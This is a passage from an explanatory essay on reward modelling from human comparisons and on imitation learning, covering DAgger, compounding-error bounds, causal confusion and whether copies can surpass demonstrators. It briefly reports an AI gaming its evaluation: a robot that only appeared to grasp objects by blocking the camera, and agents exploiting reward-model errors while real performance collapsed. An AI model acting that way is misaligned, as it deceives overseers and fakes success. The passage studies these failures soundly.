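$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}.$$

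This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians had used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The model is also the exponential rule from Jeon, Milli and Dragan's account of human feedback, applied to a choice between two options.

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2.0 and the second 0.6. Only the difference of 1.4 matters, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, or about 0.80, as the probability that a person prefers the first clip. Training minimises the loss

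$$-\sum_{i}\Big[m_i\log p_i+(1-m_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip in comparison $i$, and $m_i$ records the answer: 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and one half for a tie. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is 0.22, and a training step nudges that clip's total up and the other's down. If the person chooses the second, the loss is 1.62, and the nudge is four times as strong in the opposite direction.

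A single comparison doesn't show which moment of a clip the person liked, so every moment in the preferred clip gets some of the credit. The model learns which moments matter from many comparisons. If a car is on the road in most of the preferred clips and in the gravel in most of the others, being on the road ends up with the higher reward, whatever else was happening at the time.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. When the totals differ by 10, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip would produce a loss of 10 and strongly affect the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, the probability becomes $0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.5=0.77$. Every answer now has a predicted probability of at least 5%, which limits the loss from a slip to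 about 3.

They also trained several reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The agent's reward was the average of the models' normalised scores. To choose questions, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was meant to avoid questions with predictable answers, but in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

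Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave more consistent answers. In the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so widely. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers used the shortest length at which this start-up time no longer made up most of the time spent on a comparison. Single frames would have required many more comparisons.

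### What the agents learned

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the signals that mark the end of an episode, since an agent could otherwise learn that falling over is bad because it ends the episode.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons between pairs of clips were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reward model assigned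 reward to behaviour that usually comes before a true reward, so the agent received reward sooner.

On the four-legged ant, people did better than the program, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips of the ant standing upright. The contractors followed instructions about what good movement looked like rather than deciding for themselves. For the one-legged hopper, for example, they had to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and use its height to break near-ties. These experiments show that a reward model can recover a goal from comparisons, but much of the goal came from whoever wrote the instructions.

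The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors played each game for five minutes, then answered 5,500 comparisons. Their answers usually worked as well as the same number from the program, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. With the program answering, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It got near that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human answers, the Qbert agent failed to clear the first level, perhaps because one or two seconds of Qbert are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout. That seems to overstate the failure on Breakout, where the agent scored 20 points, and 50 with enough of the program's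 answers.

In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on contractors' judgments clearly outscored one that learned from the game's own score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns any points to learn from, but the contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking. The agent they trained did about as well as a different reinforcement learning algorithm that could already play the game.

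The backflip was a better test of the original idea because there was no existing reward to recover. The researchers answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the researchers saw about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of that experience. They also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

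They taught two more new behaviours in the same way. After 800 comparisons, a simulated half-cheetah could move forward on one leg. After about 1,300, an Enduro car kept level with other traffic for much of the time, although it had trouble when the background changed. The researchers ran each benchmark task only once with human judges, and there is no score for a backflip, so these results are little evidence of how reliably the method works. But they show that people can teach a machine to do something they could neither perform nor easily specify.

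### When the comparisons stop

The person has to keep making comparisons while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The judge in this test was a program that used the true score and made no mistakes. The problem was the clips, which all came from an unskilled agent. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the reward model hadn't been trained on, and the model's predictions there determined what the agent did next. Behavioural cloning has a related weakness, since small errors take an imitator away from the demonstrated situations. This weakness is worse in one respect with a reward model, because the agent searches for high scores and so is drawn to situations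 where the model's predictions are too high. New comparisons correct these predictions by showing the judge what the agent has found.

A well-behaved agent at the end of training doesn't guarantee a good reward model either. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze reward models after training and used them to train new agents from scratch. On the half-cheetah, they varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent better but the new agents worse, probably because a skilled agent supplies mostly clips of good running, which teach the reward model little about how a beginner should improve.

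In a second experiment, an agent in a small two-room world earned reward for staying in one of the rooms. A single reward model sometimes wrongly gave high scores to places in the other room, and some of the new agents earned almost nothing. Averaging five models removed the problem there. Both experiments used simulated judges and simple tasks, but they weaken the suggestion that learned rewards generalise more easily than behaviour. The reward models were reliable mainly for the kinds of behaviour the judge had compared.

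### The limits of the judge

Reward modelling is limited by the evaluator's judgement instead of the demonstrator's skill. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". If a person watching the toy car can't tell a 60.1-second lap from a 60.2-second one, their comparisons can't teach it to prefer the faster lap. With a stopwatch, they could keep teaching it long after it drove better than they did.

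Christiano and colleagues ran into this limit when they designed the robot tasks. The standard rewards for those tasks penalize large forces in the joints, but the researchers dropped that penalty because a person watching a video can't see those forces. Training on such comparisons discourages large joint forces only when the resulting movement looks bad.

Worse, an agent can learn to appear successful without doing the task. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges compared honestly, and the reward model may have fitted their comparisons well, but they couldn't perceive depth from that angle. The researchers noticed the trick and fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, but they might have missed a subtler trick.

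Leike and colleagues say the greatest weakness of their approach may be that agents exploit errors in the reward model. They reproduce an Atari experiment in which a new agent trained against a frozen reward model. Its predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. Better reward models can fix such errors in principle, and the successes on games and simulated robots gave them some hope that this would work in practice, but they considered it an open question.

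The preference formula also assumes that a single number can express what people want. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, still says the reason to collect preference data is that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But he objects that preferences shift over time and depend on how the question is worded, and that a reward model reduces honesty, tone, length and much else to one score. This matters less for a backflip than for a poem, where two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong.

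People can't judge the outcomes of some tasks without help. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code and a new gene released into an ecosystem, whose effects may take years to appear. They propose training agents to help with the judging. A person assessing a machine-written fantasy novel could use one agent to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, so people could train the helpers with comparisons first, then use them to judge the agent that writes the novel. They call this recursive reward modelling. They didn't know whether the helpers' mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the agents trained with their help.

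## Whether copies reach the skill of the person copied

Many early imitators, such as the simulated half-cheetah trained by behavioral cloning in Ho and Ermon's tests, didn't get close to their demonstrator's skill, so that skill wasn't what limited them. The standard explanation is compounding error, in which one mistake takes the copy outside the recorded situations and so makes further mistakes more likely. The damage depends on whether the copy can recover, and on whether it chooses from a short list of actions or has to get a quantity such as a steering angle right.

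### How mistakes add up

Let $\epsilon$ be the copy's error rate, the share of steps in the driver's laps on which the copy would choose a different action. A programmer can estimate it from laps held back from training. Let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (off the road), and let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps. The driver always makes the same choice in the same state.

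Until its first mistake, the copy does exactly what the driver would have done, so it stays in states that the driver visits. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. After that the recording is no guide to what the copy will do, and in the worst case it pays the full cost on every remaining step, including the current one. There are $T-t+1$ of those, so

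$$C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi_E)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon .$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) made famous a bound on how far an imitator can fall short of the person it copies. The bound grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the task. One factor of $T$ appears because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake, and the other because more steps remain for that mistake to affect.

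For a lap of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the expected number of bad steps when the copy never recovers is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}0.001\times0.999^{\,t-1}\times(1001-t)\approx 368 .$$

A copy that can't recover makes a mistake on about 63% of laps and loses an average of 582 steps on those laps. If the copy instead corrects each mistake at once, it loses an average of $1{,}000\times0.001=1$ step per lap. Both copies could get the same score on held-back laps. The quadratic growth is clearest on short laps, where a copy that can't recover loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200. To lose only one step in 1,000, it would need an error rate of about one in 500,000.

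Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that falls between these extremes. It behaves like a program that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 by reading its last digit and switching it. One error makes every later digit wrong until another error corrects the sequence. With the same error rate and length, about 284 digits are wrong. This problem never arises in training, because the previous digit is always correct there.

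### Asking the demonstrator about the copy's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the demonstrator's advice in the places that the copy actually reaches:

1. The demonstrator drives, and the software trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the software records the states it visits.
3. The demonstrator gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
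4. The software adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the programmer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Optionally, the demonstrator takes some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a very poor first policy doesn't fill the collection with states that later policies will never visit.

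The guarantee depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine laps in which the copy drives the first part and the demonstrator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the copy disagrees with the demonstrator at that step, and then it adds at most $u$. After $T$ such moves the copy is driving the whole lap, so the extra cost is at most $u$ times the expected number of disagreements. This gives

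$$C(\hat\pi)\le C(\pi_E)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with the lap, and the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$.

With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the middle term is 1 if the driver can undo any mistake at once and 10 if recovery takes ten steps. If the car can fall into a pit with no way out, $u$ is about 1,000 and the guarantee is no better than cloning's. Unlike the error rate in cloning's guarantee, $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy across every state collected in all $N$ rounds. Predicting what a driver does both on the road and halfway into a ditch may be harder than predicting what they do on the road alone.

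Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. A human gave the correct steering, and a linear controller had to predict it from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Cloning didn't improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, which mixes many policies at random, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

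In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned Mario that ended up against one had no example of how to get free and often stayed there. With DAgger, Mario learned to get free and travelled much farther, but still averaged only about 3,000 units in stages about 4,250 units long. Some of that shortfall may be because the planner used information the copy lacked.

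The last test was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. A program that ignored the clue got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small here because a wrong guess about one letter affects only a small part of the next input.

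DAgger requires long and difficult work from its demonstrator. The kart experiment used about 1,000 steering labels per lap for 20 laps, which is over an hour of steering at the game's rate of five labels a second. After the first lap, the human was steering a kart that didn't respond. People find this difficult because they normally judge a turn of the wheel by its effect. With a real car, someone must also let a bad policy drive badly enough to reach the states that need labels. The Mario experiment needed 100,000 labels, which were easy for a planning program to supply but would have taken a person more than five hours at the same rate.

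### Is the quadratic growth unavoidable?

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given. It doesn't show that a sensible algorithm will have that error rate or make its errors in the worst places. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show the bound was tight, cloning copies the demonstrator perfectly after one demonstration.

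They asked instead how well any algorithm could do with $N$ demonstrations in a world with $|S|$ states. In their hardest case, any action other than the demonstrator's leaves the learner with no reward for the rest of the episode. At each step, there is a chance of about $|S|/N$ that the learner meets a state it has never seen and has to guess. Over an episode of $T$ steps, its shortfall is therefore at least proportional to $|S|T^2/N$, up to the total reward available. Cloning achieves this rate, so in the worst case no method that learns only from demonstrations can do substantially better.

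Questioning the demonstrator during practice, as DAgger does, doesn't help either. A learner that departs from the advice falls into the pit and learns nothing more about the route, while one that always follows it gets the same information as an ordinary recording would provide. Knowing in advance how actions change the state does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for that case whose shortfall grows as $T^{3/2}$, so for 1,000 steps the factor is about 32,000 instead of a million.

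Four years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary cloning with the log-probability loss can avoid any dependence on the length of the task. For a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same state, the shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{N},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent. The number of steps doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the growth is linear.

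Suppose a learner has a million candidate policies, one of which is the driver's own, and 2,000 recorded laps. A candidate that departs from the driver on more than 1% of laps would agree with all 2,000 recordings with probability at most $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion. The chance that any of the million candidates is this inaccurate and still fits every recording is below 0.2%. So a candidate that fits every recording almost certainly departs from the driver on at most 1% of laps, and even if each departure ruins the lap, the copy loses no more than 1% of the possible return. This calculation does not depend on how many steps a lap has.

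The earlier figure of 368 bad steps came from assuming an error rate of 0.001 per step for laps of any length. But longer laps contain more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step should fall. The log-probability loss suits this argument because the log-probabilities of a lap's actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so training fits entire laps.

Foster and colleagues and Rajaraman and colleagues reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about time. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, the right action in a given state can change from one step to the next, so the learner must learn a separate rule for every step. A network that applies one rule throughout can reuse what it learns. In the formula, separate rules multiply $\log|\Pi|$ by $T$, which turns linear growth back into quadratic. Driving a lap is much closer to the case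 with one rule, since a bend needs the same steering whenever the car reaches it.

This result holds only if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and the demonstrator is consistent. Foster and colleagues proved that when demonstrators vary their choices, quadratic growth can return if every step carries reward, but growth is linear again if mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. Without further assumptions about the network, interactive methods can't beat cloning in either case.

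Their experiments agree with the theory. They cloned trained agents on a simulated walker for 50 to 500 steps and on the Atari game BeamRider for 50 to 300 steps. The copies' shortfall, as a share of the possible return, didn't grow as the task got longer, and on BeamRider it shrank slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. These demonstrators were programs, and the conditions of the proof fit less well for a person who gets tired or changes their mind.

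### When actions are quantities

The count of candidate policies relies on the copy making exactly the same choices as the driver on most laps. That is reasonable when the choices are words or game buttons, but a steering angle will be slightly off on the first step of every lap. How well the copy drives then depends on whether these small differences grow or shrink.

If a car's distance from the driver's line shrinks by 2% per step, new one-millimetre errors at every step never add up to more than five centimetres. If the distance instead grows by 2% per step, a single one-millimetre error becomes 20 metres after 500 steps.

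Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copy's errors can grow exponentially even when the machine settles down by itself and the demonstrator keeps it steady too. The problem is therefore not limited to delicate machines, such as a helicopter that tips over without constant correction. The copy causes the instability because it reacts to the machine's position at every step. A slightly wrong reaction can push the machine further off course, which provokes a bigger wrong reaction.

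The proof uses two machines, each with its own demonstrator, and the two sets of recordings are too similar to tell apart. Reactions that steady one machine destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't resemble either demonstrator. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded states therefore fails badly on at least one machine. The result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning when the learner can't practise on the machine. In a simulation of such a machine, doing nothing and acting at random both produced larger errors than imitation at first, but did better than every learned policy by the end.

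The researchers deliberately constructed this worst case, and the proof doesn't apply to policies that react abruptly, use memory or vary their randomness from state to state. Cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the machine may be unstable and the demonstrations aren't spread out, no choice of algorithm or network avoids exponential growth.

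### Remedies that leave the demonstrator in control

Roboticists had meanwhile adopted several practices that made cloning work better, though they only partly understood why. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains two of them as remedies for this feedback problem.

The first is action chunking. The policy observes the state, predicts a sequence of, say, eight actions, and carries them all out before observing again. If the machine is stable on its own, small errors shrink during the chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to overcorrect for them. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially in such machines. Many robot arms are in effect stable, because the policy only sets a target position and a fast built-in controller moves the arm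 there.

Machines that tolerate less error need different demonstrations. While the demonstrator drives, software adds random disturbances to the steering, and the recording pairs each state with the action the demonstrator intended. The car repeatedly drifts slightly off line and the driver brings it back, so the recording includes many recoveries. Pomerleau's shifted camera images gave ALVINN similar examples, but he needed a formula for the right correction, whereas here the driver supplies it.

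Zhang and colleagues proved that such disturbances are enough to prevent exponential growth, provided the demonstrator can recover from them, and concluded that there is no need to question the demonstrator repeatedly. On a simulated half-cheetah, large enough disturbances did about as well as DAgger. On the humanoid they were more reliable, because DAgger's poor early policies could lead it to ask about unhelpful states. Using disturbances removes much of the burden on a human teacher, who can perform the task normally apart from having to recover from them.

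Copies can also fail by averaging the demonstrator's choices. Suppose a demonstrator passes a traffic island on the left half the time, steering 20 degrees left, and on the right the other half, steering 20 degrees right. Least-squares cloning predicts the average and steers straight into the island. Diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, can represent both choices and pick one. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues combined diffusion models with simple controllers that hold the machine close to each demonstrated path. On a simulated drone, a model trained on one demonstration with these controllers and some added noise outperformed a model trained on ten demonstrations without either.

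### A new reason to ask questions

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found a reason to query the demonstrator during training even if log-probability cloning removes the penalty for long tasks and random disturbances remove the need for DAgger. The reason lies in one of Foster and colleagues' conditions, that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, which it often can't. For example, a company that trains a small language model to imitate a large one has chosen a copy that is less capable than its source.

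A demonstrator's policy can be harder to represent than the task requires. Suppose the driver passes the island on the left on some laps and on the right on others, following a complicated habit that doesn't affect the lap time. A network that copies actions uses its capacity to represent this habit, when it only needs to know that both sides are equally good and the island is bad. That is information about the *value* of each action, meaning the return the driver would go on to get after taking it.

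Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, uses no rewards and needs a network that can represent these values but not necessarily the policy. It works through the task one step at a time, querying the demonstrator for actions along its own path, then searching for a policy that would do as well as the demonstrator under every value function the network can represent. Viano and colleagues also proved that these queries are essential under this weaker assumption, because with recordings alone, the data that any algorithm needs must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's possible policies.

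The experiments tested OVI on standard control tasks, with a demonstrator network 64 units wide and learners that were often narrower. The learners used either ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions. OVI beat cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings, and its lead was largest when the learner was much smaller than the demonstrator. The number of questions in its guarantee grows with the fifth power of the task's length, so the guarantee is of little use for long tasks with a human teacher, though a large language model teaching a small one can answer far more questions than a person can.

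### Right for the wrong reasons

A copy can predict the demonstrator's actions well while relying on cues the demonstrator wasn't responding to. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem *causal confusion* in 2019. The usual example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recording, the light predicts braking better than anything visible on the road, so a network may learn to brake when the light is on. Once that network is driving, nothing else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

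Giving a network the driver's previous action as extra information can make it drive worse in the same way. Suppose a driver brakes five times in a lap of 1,000 steps, for ten steps each time. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only when braking starts or stops, which is ten steps out of 1,000, so it is 99% accurate. But a car that follows this rule from a start without braking will never brake. A network that bases its actions on the road and is wrong on 3% of steps would score worse on laps held back from training but drive much better.

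More recordings of the same kind don't necessarily fix this, since the light and the previous action stay just as predictive. DAgger supplies the missing evidence. When the car approaches an obstacle with the light off, the demonstrator labels the situation "brake", so the shortcut now fails on the training data. Ross and colleagues' cloned Mario may have had a mild form of the same problem, because its inputs included its last six actions and it tended to stay stuck once it was stuck. Block and colleagues warn that mistaking which observations cause an action is often catastrophic.

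### When the copy can't do what the person does

Better data and training could in principle fix all the failures described so far, but Christiano's objection to the copycat concerns a robot that is physically unable to match its user.

An Arbital page gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can knock them down just as the person does. Most people would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by many natural measures, its best imitation of the person is to fail every time.

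There are three possible outcomes: a fast success, a slow success and a collapse. Let $q$ be the robot's probability of a collapse and $1-q$ its probability of a slow success. If the person and the robot each make one attempt, their outcomes match only if both piles collapse, which has probability $0.05q$. This is highest, at 5%, when $q=1$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives the same answer. The divergence of the robot from the person is

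$$q\log\frac{q}{0.05}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0}.$$

The zero is the person's probability of a slow success, so the divergence is infinite if the robot has any chance of one. At $q=1$, the divergence is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. The table also gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL's classifier estimates.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of matching | Divergence of robot from person | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
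|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds slowly | 0% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time | 0.25% | Infinite | 0.66 |
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.59 |

The middle robot is as reliable as the person and only differs in being slower, yet the always-failing robot scores better on all three measures. Not every measure ranks the failing robot higher. A judge guessing whether a single attempt came from the person or the robot would be right 97.5% of the time with either robot, so the two robots tie on that test.

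The divergence of the person from the robot, which corresponds to the cloning loss, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never produce a fast success. If the robot could instead produce a fast success on at most 1% of attempts, the loss would be lowest when it did so on 1% and let the pile collapse on the other 99%. Slow successes would not reduce the loss, because they never appear in the data.

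Christiano concluded that a designer has no guarantee that an imitator will do only what its user would do, and shouldn't want one, because the right behaviour here is something the user never does. The robot's behaviour will depend on how it approximates a goal it can't reach. He saw no easy and principled way to fix this. The most obvious response, and the only one he thought researchers really understood, was to go back to maximising a score. The robot could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or a person could rate how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

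Either would solve the block problem, since a rater would prefer a slowly built tower to a heap. But the robot would then be searching for whatever scores well, and imitation was attractive because it avoided that danger. Christiano therefore still thought it worth spending time trying to fix direct imitation.

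## Whether a copy can do better than the person copied

Christiano's block-stacking robot did badly because it was slower than its user. A faster robot that copied the user perfectly would stack the blocks as quickly as the user, but it would also knock the pile over in one attempt out of twenty if the user did.

### The ceiling argument

Imitation methods score a policy by how closely it resembles the demonstrator. Write $d(\pi,\pi_E)$ for whatever the training minimises, such as the cloning loss or the divergence that GAIL's classifier estimates. The demonstrator's own policy gets the best possible score, so training that fully succeeds produces that policy and its return:

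$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_\pi d(\pi,\pi_E)=\pi_E\quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\hat\pi)=J(\pi_E).$$

The reward doesn't appear in $d$, so an improvement counts as an error like any other. If the software has to predict whether the user's next attempt will succeed, the cloning loss is 0.215 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.240 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Training to minimize this loss therefore favors the robot that succeeds less often.

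In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) also say that their game-playing agent can at best match the person it copies. They add that a copy may do worse in practice because it only approximates the demonstrator. Their argument doesn't rule out that some of the copy's errors could be helpful. It also doesn't cover cases where a programmer alters the policy after training or improves the recordings beforehand.

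### The evidence that Leike and colleagues cited

Leike and colleagues cited one paper for the claim that it is hard to outperform people by imitation alone, and another for the claim that superhuman imitators mostly perform human action sequences faster and more reliably.

For *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues recorded a person playing 42 Atari games, between three and twelve times each. A network trained only to predict the player's actions did worse than the player in every game. In 35 games, its average score was below the player's worst score.

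This supports the claim that beating people by imitation alone is difficult, but it is weak evidence that imitators can't exceed the person they copy, because most of the clones performed far below that person's level. In most games, the network couldn't perfectly predict the player's actions even on the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the player may have used information that the network didn't receive.

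Their main method, DQfD, also uses the game's score. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Before it starts playing, it trains on the recordings with several losses, including

$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+l(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E),$$

where $a_E$ is the player's action and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the network values the player's jump at 5.0 and a duck at 4.6, the loss is 0.4, and it reaches zero once the jump leads by 0.8. Other losses fit the estimates to the points that the player earned. The network then plays for itself and learns from both the recordings and its own games, but the margin applies only to the recordings, so it doesn't protect the network's own habits.

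| Game | Player's worst | Player's best | Imitation only | Demonstrations and score | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 17 | 79 | 3.5 | 308 | 275 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 | 20,200 | 8,795 | 50,200 | 51,688 |
| Hero | 35,155 | 99,320 | 5,903 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 | 34,900 | 576 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Ms Pacman | 31,781 | 55,021 | 692 | 4,696 | 3,684 |

Hester and colleagues counted 14 games in which DQfD learned to beat the player's best attempt. A similar network with no demonstrations also beat it in 11 of those games, so the game's score was enough in most of them. In Road Runner, for instance, agents typically learn to exploit the scoring in a way that looks nothing like human play. Hero is better evidence for combining demonstrations with the score, because only the network that used both beat the player. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are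 very rare, the demonstrations helped the network reach places it would almost never have found alone, but it still scored far below the player.

In the second paper, *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise the same moment of a game in videos with different colours, sizes and borders. They placed checkpoints about a second apart along one video, and the agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen resembled the next checkpoint closely enough. The agent had no record of which buttons the player had pressed, so it had to work out how to get from one checkpoint to the next.

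With this reward alone, the agent beat the average human score in three very hard games. In Private Eye it averaged 98,212 points, compared with 69,571 for an average human. But the four Private Eye videos the researchers had collected had scores between 101,500 and 101,800, all higher than the agent's average. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent averaged 37,233, while scores in the videos ranged from 6,100 to 242,900. Adding the game's score to the reward raised the agent's average to 58,175.

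The agent was therefore superhuman only in that it beat a typical player. Brown and colleagues later wrote that the method can't outperform its demonstrations. Aytar and colleagues do mention that their agent improved the timing of its jumps over an enemy while following the expert's route, which fits Leike and colleagues' remark about smoother execution. The agent could make this small improvement only because the checkpoints didn't specify what it should do between them.

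### Always taking the usual action

Suppose a task involves 20 decisions and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The person finishes without an error on $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of attempts, and so does a perfect copy. A copy that always takes the person's most common action finishes without an error every time. It doesn't need to be told which actions are right, because the person chooses the right one most often at each decision.

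Copying the person's usual choice stops working if that choice is wrong for any decision. If the person gets each of the first 19 decisions right 90% of the time and the last one right only 40% of the time, they still finish without an error on 5.4% of attempts. If they usually make the same mistake on the last decision, the copy makes it every time and never finishes without an error.

A policy that never makes the person's mistakes assigns them a probability of zero, so its imitation loss on the recordings is infinite. Programmers instead make the person's rarer actions, including occasional mistakes, less likely after training, usually by lowering a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. The software usually raises each action's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $\tau=1$ nothing changes, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability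 of the most likely action approaches 1. If each decision has a right option at 90% and a wrong one at 10%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of choosing the right one to 98.8% and the chance of getting through 20 decisions without an error to 78%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a copy sampled at a low enough temperature always beats a demonstrator whose mistakes are uniformly random. Suppose there are 20 possible actions, and a demonstrator picks the best one 10% of the time and picks at random from all 20 the other 90%. The best action then has a probability of 14.5% and each other action 4.5%, so a copy that always takes the most likely action always picks the best one.

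People's mistakes are rarely random. A beginner at chess falls for the same traps repeatedly. Low temperature can also remove correct behaviour. Pearce and Zhu's agent for the shooting game Counter-Strike chose its actions 16 times a second. Its movements were jerky when sampled from the predicted probabilities, so they had it take the most likely movement instead. But the probability of reloading, jumping or firing rarely exceeded 50% at any single moment. A player who is certain to fire within the next second could do so at any of 16 moments, so at each one the most likely prediction is that they won't. Pearce and Zhu therefore had to sample those actions.

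The finished agent played about as well as a casual human player. The person who supplied the cleanest demonstrations was in the top 10% of Counter-Strike players, so removing jerky movements was far from enough to make the agent better than that player.

### Pooling attempts and pooling people

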